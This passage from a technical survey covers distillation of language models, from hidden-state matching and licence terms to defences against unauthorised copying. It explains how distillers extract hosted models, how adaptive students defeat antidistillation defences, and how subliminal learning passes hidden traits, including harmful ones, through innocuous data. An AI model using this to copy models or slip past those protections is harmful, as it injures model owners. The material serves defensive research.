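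The projection can also shrink the teacher's vectors. *Do We Really Need Multimodal Emotion Language Models Larger Than 1B Parameters?* (2026) uses a fixed matrix to reduce them from 4,096 numbers to the student's 1,024. *DistillLens* (2026) uses the logit lens to turn the teacher's and student's intermediate hidden states into token probabilities, then compares those probabilities.

### Comparing tokens with each other

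Relation matching needs no projection. Suppose the next token's hidden state is (1, 2, 2) in the teacher and (2, 1) in the student. The cosine similarity between the two tokens is 0.89 in the teacher and 0.80 in the student, and training reduces the difference. A text of 100 tokens gives a 100 by 100 grid of similarities in both models, even if their hidden states have different lengths. Applying the same rotation to all of a model's hidden states doesn't change the grid either, so the student doesn't have to learn the teacher's arbitrary coordinates.

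*MiniLM* (2020) applied this idea to attention, the mechanism that moves information between tokens. An attention layer computes three vectors for each token, called the query, key and value. It compares queries with keys to calculate how much each token should take from the others, then mixes the values in those proportions. MiniLM's student copied the proportions in the teacher's last layer and the relations between its value vectors. According to Vujanic and Rückstieß, this requires the teacher and student to have the same number of attention heads, which are the parallel sets of comparisons within a layer.

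*MiniLMv2* (2020) compared queries with queries, keys with keys and values with values. The last layer was the best one to copy from the smaller BERT, but an upper-middle layer was better for the larger one.

### Storing the teacher's signals

A distiller can run the teacher alongside the student or record its hidden states once and reuse them. Recording takes a lot of space. These are the sizes for one token in Qwen3-0.6B, which has 28 layers, at two bytes a number:

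| Signal | Numbers | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Full logits | 151,936 | 304 KB |
| Outputs of all 28 layers | 28,672 | 57 KB |
| Output of one layer | 1,024 | 2 KB |

The full logits take five times as much space as all the layers' outputs combined because this model has a small hidden dimension and a large vocabulary. Nobody with the weights needs to store the full logits, because they can be computed by multiplying the normalised last hidden state by the output layer. That hidden state takes 2 KB and gives all 151,936 logits.

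In practice, distillers save storage by keeping only the highest logits, but hidden states have no similar shortcut. Guigon and colleagues kept 128 logits per token and the hidden states from one of their teacher's 34 layers. At two bytes a number, storing that layer's states for the 150 billion tokens of their training collection would take about 770 terabytes, and storing all 34 layers would take 26 petabytes.

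### A test with equal computing budgets

Guigon and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained a 3.4-billion-parameter teacher with the Gemma 3 architecture and distilled it into students with 123 million and 735 million parameters. Both students started from random weights, and the smaller trained on up to 108 billion tokens and the larger on up to 168 billion.

The researchers trained the student on hidden states in two ways. In joint training, the student learned to match the teacher's logits and its middle layer at the same time. In the second, based on a 2015 method called FitNets, the lower half of the student first learned to match the teacher's middle layer, using 1% to 5% of the training budget, and the student then trained on logits as usual. The researchers gave every method, including training on logits alone, the same amount of computing and tried several learning rates and other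 settings for each. The accuracy in the table is the average over five tests of common sense, science and language understanding.

| Training | Loss, 123M | Loss, 735M | Accuracy, 123M | Accuracy, 735M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text only, no teacher | 3.063 | 2.639 | 50.4% | 60.3% |
| Logits | 3.005 | 2.609 | 52.1% | 61.7% |
| Logits and middle layer together | 3.005 | 2.608 | 52.3% | 61.5% |
| Middle layer first, then logits | 3.000 | 2.607 | 51.8% | 61.4% |

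The teacher's logits lowered the loss by 0.058 for the small student and 0.030 for the large one. Adding hidden states lowered it by at most another 0.005 and 0.002, respectively, and didn't reliably improve accuracy.

Matching the middle layer first probably does reduce the loss slightly, since the gain appeared at every combination of settings that Guigon and colleagues compared. They lacked the resources for the repeated runs needed to confirm this statistically. The gain was largest where training on logits went badly and almost vanished where it went well. The researchers suggest that the first phase gives the student a better starting point without changing what it can eventually learn.

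They used only one teacher layer and barely tuned the hidden-state part, so a better method might gain more from hidden states. Still, their result casts doubt on many earlier reports of larger gains. They point out that most of those reports compared students trained on the same number of tokens, even when the hidden-state version used more computing per token, and that researchers rarely tuned the logit-only version as carefully as their own method.

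### When hidden states help

Yu, Wen and Mou, at the University of Alberta, found much larger gains with students that had only three layers. Their teacher was a 12-layer BERT, trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The table shows the students' accuracy on that task.

| Student's starting weights | Logits alone | Plus hidden states, layers in order | Plus hidden states, layers in reverse |
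|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 63.2% | 72.5% | 69.3% |
| Copied from the teacher | 77.4% | 79.7% | 79.2% |

Training on hidden states added 9.3 points for the student that started with random weights but only 2.3 for the student that started with some of the teacher's layers. In English-Romanian translation with 100,000 training sentences, it raised the random-we
ight student from 8.0 to 18.1 BLEU and the other from 22.4 to 22.7. On a task that turns data tables into sentences, it lowered the random-weight student's score from 38.8 to 32.6, perhaps because the student overfitted.

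Guigon and colleagues also trained their student models from random weights. Those students gained almost nothing from hidden states, but they had billions of tokens to learn from. Hidden states apparently help a student learn faster when it knows little and has little data, and matter less as training continues. This would fit the idea that hidden states give the student a better starting point.

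Surprisingly, matching the layers in reverse order works nearly as well. The Alberta team's explanation is that the teacher's layers all lie in roughly the same direction from the student's starting vector, so pulling the student towards any of them moves it in a useful direction.

The choice of layer mattered more in *Compact Language Models via Pruning and Knowledge Distillation* (Muralidharan, Sreenivas and colleagues, 2024), which describes how NVIDIA made its Minitron models. The researchers removed 16 of the 32 layers of Nemotron-4, a 15-billion-parameter model, and retrained what was left with the original as teacher. With logits alone, the loss was 2.155. Matching the third-last layer of each model, together with the vectors that enter the first layer, lowered it to 2.141. Matching the student's last layer to the teacher's 16th instead gave a loss of 2.240, which was worse than using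 logits alone.

When Muralidharan and colleagues made the model narrower but kept all 32 layers, training on hidden states added nothing. After 18.9 billion tokens, the student scored 58.0% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, compared with 58.3% for logits alone. They therefore recommend hidden states only after a large cut in depth. Even then, NVIDIA doesn't seem to have found them worth the trouble. Its follow-up, *LLM Pruning and Distillation in Practice* (2024), halved the depth of Llama 3.1 8B and used only logits. *Bielik-Minitron-7B* (2026), a Polish model with a more moderate cut, also used only logits.

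A newer test found a larger benefit. Yu, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Enabling Performant and Flexible Model-Internal Observability for LLM Inference*, fine-tuned the 36-layer Qwen3-8B on half of HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test of common sense, and made students from 9, 18 or 24 of its layers. Training on hidden states raised accuracy from 33.8% to 36.2% with 9 layers, from 52.2% to 55.1% with 18, and from 62.8% to 64.8% with 24. The gain didn't grow steadily with the number of layers removed. The experiment is weaker evidence than the Google DeepMind study because it was also a demonstration of software for recording hidden states, used only one task and showed no sign of repeated runs.

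Hidden states should also help when the student's architecture processes text differently from the teacher's. Such a student can't simply copy the teacher's layers, so it is closer to the students that start with random weights. But this is an inference from the Alberta results, and the size of the benefit would depend on how much data the student has.

These gains are small compared with the gain from starting with the teacher's weights. In NVIDIA's experiment, a student that kept half of the teacher's layers had a loss of 2.155 after training on 1.8 billion tokens, compared with 3.953 for a model of similar size that started from random weights. Training on hidden states lowered the student's loss by 0.014.

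### Permission and possession

A model's licence determines whether people who have its weights may distil it. The Apache 2.0 licence, which covers Gemma 4 and GPT-oss-20b, lets anyone "prepare Derivative Works of" the material and has no clause about training other models. Distilling these models isn't adversarial, even if the owner dislikes the result.

Other licences let people download a model but limit what they may train with it. Meta's licence for Llama 2 forbids using the model or its outputs "to improve any other large language model", apart from Llama 2 and its derivatives. The Llama 3.1 licence dropped that rule. Anyone who trains a model with Llama 3.1 and distributes it must instead put "Llama" at the start of its name, as NVIDIA did with Llama-3.1-Minitron-4B. Google's terms for earlier Gemma models count a student as a derivative of Gemma if it learned through "distillation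 methods that use intermediate data representations", such as hidden states, so Google's restrictions on use apply to the student too.

These rules are hard to enforce because the owner can't see what a distiller does on its own machines. Distillers also don't always use the extra access that open weights give them. Thinking Machines, for example, may have done ordinary training on text from an open-weight model. Tom's Hardware relays a claim by the *South China Morning Post* that the company used Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5 to generate early training data for its own model, Inkling.

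A company that hosts a closed model for its developer may have the weights on its machines but no right to train on them. Private contracts and the security around the model determine what its staff can read. Recording hidden states wouldn't necessarily slow the service much. The software by Yu, Xiong and colleagues added 0.4% to 6.8% to the running time when it recorded them during large batches of requests. Limits on the public interface don't affect the host, so the defence against a dishonest host is to control who can run software next to the model.

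Someone who steals a model's weights has the same technical access as someone who downloads an open model. There are no public reports of a student model being trained on a stolen model's hidden states, but that isn't strong evidence that it has never happened, because the training would leave no trace on the owner's systems.

### Why distil a model that one already has?

Anyone who has the weights can run the model or fine-tune it for a new purpose, which is a good objection to treating hidden-state distillation as a major threat. A thief who wants the strongest possible model would do better to use the original than distill it, because students are usually weaker than their teachers. In NVIDIA's tests, the 8-billion-parameter Minitron scored 63.8% on MMLU, and its 15-billion-parameter teacher scored 66.6%.

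But Minitron is also about half the size, so it is cheaper to run. It needed 94 billion training tokens, while NVIDIA's earlier 8-billion-parameter model was trained from scratch on 3.8 trillion and scored only 54.7%. Someone with a stolen model too large for their hardware would have a strong reason to shrink it this way. A further test shows why they would use both the weights and the teacher's output. With equal computing, a 4-billion-parameter model trained from scratch scored 24.4% on MMLU, no better than guessing. A model cut down from the teacher and retrained on ordinary text scored 24.6%, and one cut down and distilled scored 37.8%.

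A distiller may also want an architecture that the teacher doesn't have, such as one that handles long texts more efficiently, and fine-tuning can't provide that.

The remaining motive is to hide where a model came from. If a company publishes a fine-tuned copy of someone else's model, anyone can compare the two files and find that most of the weights are nearly the same. A student trained from random weights would not show this similarity, but it would lose the benefit of starting from the teacher's weights, which helped most in NVIDIA's experiment. Hiding the origin this way would therefore be expensive, and a company that keeps the model on its own servers publishes no weights for anyone to compare.

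### Traits from the teacher's starting weights

Distillation can pass on traits that the student's maker did not intend. In 2025 Cloud and colleagues reported that a student could pick up a teacher's preferences from data unrelated to those preferences, which they called subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes and repeats the procedure. The researchers tell a teacher that it loves cats, then ask it to continue lists of random three-digit numbers. They delete any answer that contains something other than numbers and fine-tune a student on the rest. When asked for its favourite animal, the student says "cat" more often than it did before fine-tuning.

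Cloud and colleagues attribute this to the teacher and student starting from the same weights. Suppose a model has only two weights, a and b, both zero. The numbers it writes depend on a + b, and its preference for cats depends on a. Fine-tuning the teacher raises a to 1, which also changes the numbers it writes. A student that starts from the same zeros and learns to match those numbers by gradient descent ends at a = 0.5 and b = 0.5. It now writes the same numbers as the teacher and has half the teacher's preference for cats, although it was trained only on numbers.

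The same holds for larger models as long as the changes are small. Let Δ be the change that fine-tuning made to the teacher's weights, and let J describe how the outputs respond to the weights. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about JΔ, and one training step with squared error changes the student's weights by a multiple of JᵀJΔ. The overlap between this step and the teacher's own change is

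Δ · JᵀJΔ = ‖JΔ‖²

which is never negative. Imitating the teacher on any text therefore moves the student towards the teacher, or at least not away from it. In a model with different starting weights, the liking for cats may depend on quite different numbers, and the argument no longer applies.

The same argument may explain how students in Nie and colleagues' Qwen3 experiment learned some arithmetic from Wikipedia articles.

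Researchers dispute how robust the effect is. Nief and colleagues found that it depends on LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that saves compute by freezing the original weights and learning a small correction to them. The rank of the correction limits how complex it can be. Before training, 8.9% of a Qwen model's answers about its favourite animal mentioned wolves. After training on numbers from a teacher that preferred wolves, this rose to 50.4% at rank 32 but only 10.3% at rank 512, and the effect disappeared when they fine-tuned all the weights. The effect also depended on the system prompt, the standing instruction at the start of a conversation. One student mentioned wolves 97.9% of the time under the prompt used in training and 0.9% under another.

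*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (October 2026) contradicts much of this. In its experiments, transfer occurred without LoRA, and between models with different starting weights, training data, sizes and architectures. The experiments used base models, which have had no training as chatbots, and one setting used on-policy distillation. Either difference might explain the disagreement. The earlier *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (June 2026) describes the effect as occurring mainly between models with the same starting weights.

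For a student built from a teacher's own layers, this dispute hardly matters, because the teacher's habits are copied with the weights. It matters for a student that learns only from outputs, whether it starts from the same open base model as its teacher or a different one. *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (2026) warns that such a student could inherit harmful behaviour even if every training example is harmless. Filtering the examples wouldn't prevent this, so whoever trains the student also has to test its behaviour afterwards.

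## Tests of defences that alter what the teacher returns

A company that keeps its model on its own servers can shorten the list of scores it returns, restrict token biases or add noise to embeddings. It can also change the text itself, ideally so that people can still use it but a student model learns little from it. Jiang tested nine defences of this last kind in *DistillGuard* (2026), and only one clearly hurt the student.

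### DistillGuard's nine defences

Jiang's teacher was Qwen3-14B with its thinking phase switched off, and the student was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which could already follow instructions. The teacher answered 10,000 prompts once each: 3,000 in mathematics, 3,000 in programming and 4,000 open-ended. Jiang then applied each defence to the same stored answers and trained a fresh student on the result. The simulated distiller trained on the answers it received without checking them.

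In three of the defences, a second model paraphrased the answers with varying degrees of freedom. Three others replaced 5%, 15% or 30% of the answers with plausible wrong ones, which the teacher had been asked to write. Two cut the answers off after 512 or 1,024 tokens. The last removed the chain of thought, so the reply to a mathematics problem might be just "42".

The table shows the strongest version of each defence. The tests were 500 competition problems, 164 Python exercises, and 80 conversations that a language model scored from 1 to 10. The last column shows the accuracy an honest user would get.

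| Defence | Student, mathematics | Student, programming | Student, conversation | Teacher, mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8% | 91.5% | 8.20 | 78.4% |
| Freest paraphrase | 69.4% | 90.2% | 8.41 | 72.2% |
| 30% wrong answers | 66.6% | 93.9% | 7.63 | 60.0% |
| Cut at 512 tokens | 64.4% | 93.3% | 8.10 | 68.2% |
| Chain of thought removed | 31.4% | 93.9% | 7.74 | 12.6% |

Jiang measures protection as the student's score with the defence divided by its score without it, and harm to honest users as the share of the teacher's score that the defence destroys. When the defence returned 30% wrong answers, the student kept 98% of its mathematics score, while the teacher's score for honest users fell by almost a quarter. Paraphrasing gave no protection and broke enough programs to lower the teacher's programming score by 9% to 12%.

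The protection measure compares the student's final scores with and without a defence, and ignores how much the student gained. Jiang's results table has no row for the student before distillation. If that student already scored 67% in mathematics, a defence that blocked all learning would still leave it with 99% of the undefended score. Some of the defences may therefore look useless only because this student had little to learn from this teacher.

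### What answers teach without the working

Removing the chain of thought more than halved the student's mathematics score but did not lower its programming score, which was four exercises higher than that of the student trained without the defence, probably by chance. Jiang attributes the difference between mathematics and programming to programs containing their own reasoning. A working function shows the whole method, even without comments, whereas an answer such as 42 doesn't show how it was reached. Hiding reasoning therefore protects skills with short answers much better than it protects coding, which was a target in most of the campaigns reported in 2026.

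The 31.4% doesn't show what a distiller would get from a commercial service that hides its reasoning, because such services usually still explain their answers. Jiang's teacher had no thinking phase to hide, so the undefended student, which scored 67.8%, learned from roughly the kind of explained answer that those services return. *The Distillation Game* (Allouah, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) also found that students gained some ability from the summaries that commercial models show in place of their reasoning.

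The teacher's drop to 12.6% is odd, because deleting the working from a finished solution shouldn't change the answer. Perhaps the deletion also removed or garbled many answers, or the teacher had to answer without working anything out. Either way, the student probably trained on many bad answers, and training on correct ones might have harmed it less. Jiang attributes the student's drop to a habit of skipping steps, and suggests a distiller could partly repair this by training the student to produce its own working.

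### Nasty teachers and noisy probabilities

Older defences protected classifiers, which return a probability for every possible label. In 2019 Orekondy and colleagues distorted these probabilities to mislead the student's training. In 2021 Haoyu Ma and colleagues trained a "nasty teacher", which keeps its first choice but spreads the remaining probability evenly over the wrong answers. In the cat example from the first section, this teacher would still give "sofa" 66.4%, but "bed", "roof" and "tractor" would get 11.2% each, so a student would learn that "tractor" is as likely as "bed".

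A classifier remains useful despite this because its users mostly look at the top label. But a language model that samples its text would output the wrong word, putting the cat on a tractor, in one sentence out of nine. *Antidistillation Sampling* (Savani, Trockman and colleagues, 2025) also points out that these teachers distort a given input the same way every time, so a distiller could learn to reverse the distortion. *DOGe* (Li, Tan and colleagues, 2025) notes that such defences assume a student that copies the teacher's scores, so they do nothing against one that learns from text.

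Researchers are still developing these defences for services that return probabilities. *Towards Distillation-Resistant Large Language Models* (Fang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a learned transformation of the teacher's logits, and *ADS-C* (2026) adapts antidistillation sampling to classifiers.

### Antidistillation sampling

A teacher can usually continue a text in several good ways. Antidistillation sampling steers it towards those that would most harm a student trained on them. The provider doesn't know which student the distiller will use, so it estimates the harm using a small model of its own, called the proxy.

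Ideally, the provider would train the proxy on each candidate token for one small step and measure how much its loss ℓ on a set of reasoning problems rises. With a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens, nobody could do this at every position. But for a small step, the rise is proportional to the overlap of two gradients:

Δ(token) = ∇ℓ · ∇log p(token)

The overlap is the same whichever gradient the provider follows. Instead of moving the proxy along the token's gradient and measuring the loss, it can move the proxy along the loss's gradient and measure the token's probability:

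Δ(token) ≈ [ log p₊(token) − log p₋(token) ] / 2ε

Here p₊ comes from a copy of the proxy whose weights have moved a small distance ε in the direction that makes it worse at the problems, and p₋ from a copy that has moved the other way. The provider makes the two copies once. At each position, both score the whole vocabulary, and a token that the worse copy likes more than the better copy gets a positive Δ. The teacher then draws its next token with probability proportional to

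exp( log p(token) / T + λ Δ(token) )

where p is now the teacher's probability, T the temperature and λ the strength of the defence. Suppose the teacher gives "so" 70% and "hence" 30%, Δ is −1 for "so" and +1 for "hence", T is 1 and λ is 0.5. The teacher now writes "so" 46% of the time and "hence" 54%. A nonsense token that starts with a probability of 0.01% and also has a Δ of +1 would stay below 0.02%, which is why the text can remain sensible.

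On school mathematics problems from GSM8K, a mild setting lowered a 7-billion-parameter teacher's accuracy from 90% to 89% and the student's from 65% to 56%. The proxy was a Qwen model and the student a Llama model, so the provider doesn't have to guess the student's model family. Only a much stronger setting pushed the student below the score it had before distillation, and that setting lowered the teacher's accuracy to about 70%. Savani and colleagues could get the same result by raising the temperature alone, but the teacher's accuracy then fell to 20%.

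Answering honest users also takes more computing, because the two copies of the proxy have to run for every token. Savani and colleagues estimate that this doubles the computing needed to generate text. Allouah and colleagues found that generation took 2.9 times as long on GSM8K and 3.9 times as long on harder mathematics.

### DOGe

Li and colleagues avoid the extra computing by building the disturbance into the teacher. They freeze every layer except the output layer and retrain that for 100 steps. For each token, the loss is in effect

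L = −log p(correct token) − λ m KL(p ‖ q)

where p is the teacher's distribution and q the proxy student's. The factor m is 1 for tokens in the working and 0 for tokens in the final answer. Lowering this loss keeps the teacher accurate but pushes its working away from anything the proxy would expect.

The 7-billion-parameter teacher gained 1.5 points on GSM8K and lost 2.4 on a set of science questions. Students with about 1 billion parameters did far worse after learning from it. A Gemma student lost 22.7 points on GSM8K and 39.0 on common-sense questions, although the retraining had used only mathematics.

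It's unclear which baseline these losses are measured against. One passage in *DOGe* compares the students with others that learned from the ordinary teacher, but a figure caption describes the comparison models as undistilled. If the caption is right, the training left the students worse than before. A distiller would notice that as soon as they tested the student, and could discard the data.

Accuracy also doesn't measure all of the harm to honest users. In the example that Li and colleagues present as a success, the teacher's working contains extra expressions of doubt and redundant checks. In a rare failure, the working became a jumble of languages and stray words, followed by the right answer. The defence is also sensitive to λ, and roughly tripling it from its default reduced both the teacher's and the student's accuracy to nearly zero.

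DOGe does little for a provider that already hides its model's reasoning, because it is designed to leave the final answer alone. Li and colleagues also argue that the protection remains if the weights become public. That may be true of the text, but DOGe doesn't change the earlier layers, so someone with the weights could still train a student on those layers' hidden states.

### Shared randomness across accounts

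Antidistillation sampling and DOGe both give every user altered text. *Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling* (Diao, Gai and colleagues, 2026) changes only the random numbers that the service uses to pick tokens. It is aimed at distillers who spread queries over many accounts so that each account looks harmless.

The service sorts each query by meaning into one of many buckets and counts how many queries the account has sent to that bucket. A secret function turns the bucket and the count into a seed, the starting point for the random numbers. An account never gets the same seed twice, so its answers follow the teacher's usual distribution and are independent of each other. But the first query in a given bucket gets the same seed on every account. If a distiller sends one problem from 50 new accounts, hoping for 50 different solutions, the service returns the same solution 50 times.

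In the simplest case, with no prompts, K accounts that each make T queries get only T different outputs in total instead of K × T. Diao and colleagues show that the usual bound on the gap between a student's training loss and its loss on new data then shrinks as 1/√T instead of 1/√(KT). With 50 accounts, the bound is about seven times as large.

For the language tests, a very large Qwen3.5 model with thinking switched off answered ten wordings of each training problem. To allow for imperfect sorting, wordings in the same bucket shared a seed 70% of the time.

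| Test and student | Before | Ordinary sampling | Shared seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, Llama-3.1-8B | 43.6% | 73.4% | 62.7% |
| GSM8K, DeepSeek-Math-7B | 23.7% | 73.2% | 60.1% |
| MATH, Llama-3.1-8B | 13.5% | 28.2% | 22.5% |
| MATH, DeepSeek-Math-7B | 6.2% | 32.7% | 27.6% |
| HumanEval, Qwen2.5-7B | 56.7% | 72.0% | 65.2% |

The students kept between 56% and 81% of the gains they would have made without the defence, so it weakens distillation but does not stop it. Unlike most of the defences in DistillGuard, it also affected programming.

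How well the defence works depends on how accurate the sorting is. In a test with 50 simulated accounts and an image generator, fully shared randomness and perfect sorting raised the student's error score (FID, where lower is better) from 8.5 to 29.8. When only 70% of the randomness was shared and the sorting was right about 70% of the time, the score rose only to 9.2. The theoretical guarantee of a benefit also holds only if the distiller's queries fall into far fewer buckets than it has accounts, a condition that fits a distiller copying one narrow skill better than one copying a general chatbot.

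An honest user with one account loses almost nothing. People who use many accounts for good reasons, such as researchers running a large evaluation, would get less varied answers, and Diao and colleagues suggest giving them separate access. The method can't protect a service that returns log-probabilities, because it doesn't change the probabilities.

### Students that choose what to learn from

All of these results assume a passive student that trains equally on everything the teacher returns. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) shows that antidistillation sampling and DOGe both solve versions of the same problem, in which the provider seeks the permitted alteration that most harms an assumed student. A real distiller need not behave like that student and can inspect the data before training on it.

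Allouah and colleagues tested this with a student that gives more weight to the examples that seem most useful to it. It sends no extra queries and doesn't rewrite anything. They compared antidistillation sampling with a cheaper defence of their own, called product of experts, in which the teacher samples from a blend of its own distribution and a weak proxy's:

probability ∝ p_teacher^(1−γ) × p_proxy^γ

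If the teacher gives the right one of two possible steps 80% and the proxy gives it 40%, the blend at γ = 0.65 gives it 56%. The defence thus holds the teacher back where it is much more confident than the weak model. These are the results on GSM8K:

| Defence | Teacher | Passive student | Adaptive student | Generation time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87% | 57% | 57% | 1.0× |
| Antidistillation sampling | 82% | 34% | 52% | 2.9× |
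| Product of experts | 82% | 39% | 49% | 1.6× |

Antidistillation sampling lowered the passive student's score by 23 points but the adaptive student's by only 5, about as much as it lowered the teacher's. That is little protection for a defence that nearly triples generation time. Product of experts did slightly better against the adaptive student, but the difference is small compared with the variation between runs. It left the reasoning more readable, as graded by a language model that largely agreed with a human rater. On the harder MATH problems, the passive student scored 9% and the adaptive one 13% under both defences, compared with 15% for a student of the undefended teacher.

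These figures are a lower limit on what a determined distiller could recover, since the student only reweighted text it already had. Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026), in *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?*, independently reached a similar conclusion. They kept the models and training set-up of the original antidistillation experiments and varied what the distiller could do. The defence reduced the student's accuracy by around 40% or by only a few percent, depending on the distiller's budget and which features the service offered.

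They conclude from this that a fair test should allow the distiller at least as many queries as an honest user of the weakened service would need, because a defence that makes answers worse also makes honest users ask more often. They also warn that a provider that trusts a defence tested only on weak opponents may be worse off than one with no defence, because it may stop looking for something better.

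Newer work has begun to test defences against more active distillers. *Antidistillation is Cheap* (November 2026) alters the style of the teacher's reasoning, then has a paraphrasing model clean it up before the student trains, but the paraphrasing didn't undo the damage. According to the paper, a general-purpose language model would be harder to defend against, because a paraphraser mostly changes wording and can't reliably remove structural oddities.

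### Proving copying afterwards

A watermark in text, like the watermarks for embeddings, can help to prove copying but doesn't prevent it. In a common design, a secret key marks about half of the vocabulary as favoured at each position, and the teacher outputs favoured tokens slightly more often than it otherwise would. A student trained on this text picks up some of that bias. If 560 of 1,000 tokens from a suspected copy are favoured, the odds of that happening by chance are less than 1 in 10,000.

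Diao and colleagues cite a 2024 finding that such traces can survive in a student even when only a small fraction of its training text was watermarked. *Antidistillation Fingerprinting* (Xu, Kirchenbauer and colleagues, 2026) uses a method closer to antidistillation sampling, with a penalty during generation that is meant to leave a detectable fingerprint in the student.

*Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026) uses a model to rewrite the teacher's reasoning before the user sees it. It reports a strong effect on students, no loss of teacher accuracy, and watermarks that can be detected with essentially no false alarms. Allouah and colleagues found that rewriting can make the reasoning considerably worse, which matters to users who want to check it.

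As with embeddings, the provider must be able to query the suspected copy. A positive result shows only that the student learned from the teacher's text. For example, a clear watermark in a student trained on the GPT-5-Chat answers that Microsoft published wouldn't prove that the student's maker had broken OpenAI's terms.
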